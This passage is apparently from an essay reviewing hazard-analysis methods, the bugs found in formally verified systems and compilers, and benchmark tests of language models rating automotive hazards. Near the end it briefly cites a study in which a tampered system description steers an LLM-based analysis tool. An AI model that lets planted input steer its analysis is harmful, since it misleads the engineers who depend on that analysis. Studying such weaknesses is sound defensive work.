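| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The differences in the first column were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this measure recall, which normally means the share of everything there is to find. Here, though, the total was only what the groups had written down, so a danger that all of them missed didn't lower anyone's score. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, which suggests either that no two groups wrote the same requirement or that nobody removed the duplicates. STPA also took longer, so per minute it produced only about 10% more than FMEA.

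The comparison is based on only nine lists by students, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. It was also not entirely neutral, because the research group included a developer of STPA software, who took part in the pilot study, and the classification of requirement types came partly from a book by Leveson. The students did not know the hypotheses, though.

Leveson and colleagues had earlier compared STPA with the aerospace industry's recommended process on an aircraft wheel brake. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the standard process missed, especially those involving software, people and operations. That is plausible, but Leveson invented STPA. Newer methods don't always do better. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees*, 18 participants from industry and universities tried a modern version of fault trees, and the number of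 correct solutions did not differ significantly from the number with the ordinary version.

A much better test, which none of these comparisons ran, would use a system that later failed. Researchers would give analysts only the documents that existed before the failure, keep the outcome secret, and count how many of the analysts' lists included the failure.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examines 369 robot accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019, along with three risk assessments from large manufacturers of electronic parts. The assessments listed 27, 10 and 33 hazards, and 46 of the 70 were mechanical. Lee and colleagues attributed 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which somebody had entered a dangerous place or reached into a dangerous part. They conclude that risk assessments overlook psychological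 and organisational causes.

The study can't show how many accidents the assessments missed, because the accidents happened elsewhere. Lee and colleagues say that all three assessments excluded managerial factors, but one listed four managerial hazards. An assessor who writes "the arm can crush a person" covers many of the 148 cases without explaining why anyone would go near the arm, but that explanation matters for choosing a remedy. If people reach in because castings jam, a better conveyor will probably help more than a warning sign.

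### What proof adds

All these methods depend on an analyst thinking of the right case. A formal proof, however, covers every run of a program, including those nobody would think to test. It establishes that the program meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. An engineer could prove that the robot's controller never sends a restart command while its stored value indicates that someone is inside, but the proof would not establish that the stored value is correct.

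Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each was designed to run on several computers that have to keep their data consistent. The search lasted more than eight months and turned up 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved program to the network and the operating system | 11 |
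| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Proved protocols | 0 |

In one system, the connecting code worked only if a single read from the network returned a whole request, and the server crashed when only part of one had arrived. In another, the servers relied on a network that never lost or repeated a message, but they sent messages by a method that allows both. Two of the bugs in the tools could cause the tools to accept an incorrect program as proved.

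These were only three research prototypes, but the absence of bugs in their protocols is impressive, because Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs. The bugs in the prototypes were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, which makes it easier to decide where to test. Testing tools that Fonseca and colleagues built for those areas detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

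In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. They translated each program with several compilers and looked for different results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

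One of the compilers was CompCert, much of which has been proved correct. Yang and colleagues found six translation errors in its unproved front end. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of the processor omitted the limit on a 16-bit field, so a number could be too large to fit, as on Ariane 5. But they found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where all the other compilers had them. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no mistranslations, even after they had spent about six years of processor time testing it.

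In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, someone who worked on CompCert recalls that the same testing tool found missing cases in later versions of the compiler, which made it stop with an internal error. Stopping is annoying but much safer than silently producing the wrong instructions.

### Can language models do the analysis?

Language models can fill in a hazard table in seconds, and several teams have built tools that use them. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, report high accuracy on STPA tasks from real projects, but they were testing their own software.

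Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained much less encouraging results in *SAFARI*. They tested nine models on 1,000 cases from a collection of 3,000 that certified safety engineers had analysed for the car industry. In all the cases, the malfunction was that the car produced drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe how this could cause harm in a given situation and who was at risk. They also had to rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. A table in the industry's standard converts these ratings into a safety level from A (the least demanding) to D, or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough.

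The models mostly scored above 0.9 out of 1 for identifying who was at risk, but none scored above 0.2 for reconstructing the chain of events that led to the harm. Wu and colleagues write that models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the low reconstruction scores. In one case, the expert described a car going downhill with another vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model's description left out both the slope and the distance.

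The models also did poorly on safety levels. Their best score was 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules, based on facts such as the speed difference between two vehicles, scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the rate at which they wrongly rated level A, B or C hazards as QM from 14.9% to 41.0% of cases. The models also overrated some hazards. One rated a level B hazard as D because it underestimated the driver's chance to react. Overrating a hazard wastes money, but wrongly dismissing one is a serious error because it may never get a safeguard. In cybersecurity, *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models rated risks consistently lower than senior professionals did.

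Every question in the SAFARI benchmark includes the malfunction, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can discover hazards or how many it would invent. To measure both, researchers would have to give a model only the design and compare the hazards it lists with a list made by experts, counting the matches, omissions and inventions. Experts would also have to check the apparent inventions, since some might be real hazards they had missed.

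A tool that helps with hazard analysis can create its own hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and identifies several, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before the tool's error checks are resolved.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

Every method here searches a description that people have written or drawn, such as a parts list, a control structure or a formal specification. If the description of the die-casting cell had left out the steel post, even careful analysis would have missed the danger. No method can show that its list of hazards is complete. The 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218-2, which Hamrikova and colleagues quote, states that "it is not possible to provide an exhaustive list" of significant hazards for robot applications.

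A company can roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team lists 40 hazards, the second lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so about ten are missing from both.

This estimate assumes that the teams' oversights are independent. Knight and Leveson's tests of student programs suggest that people tend to overlook the same things, in which case more than ten hazards are missing. Two teams working from the same drawings will both miss a post that the drawings leave out. The company would probably learn more by giving the drawings to one team and having the other spend a night shift beside the robot.
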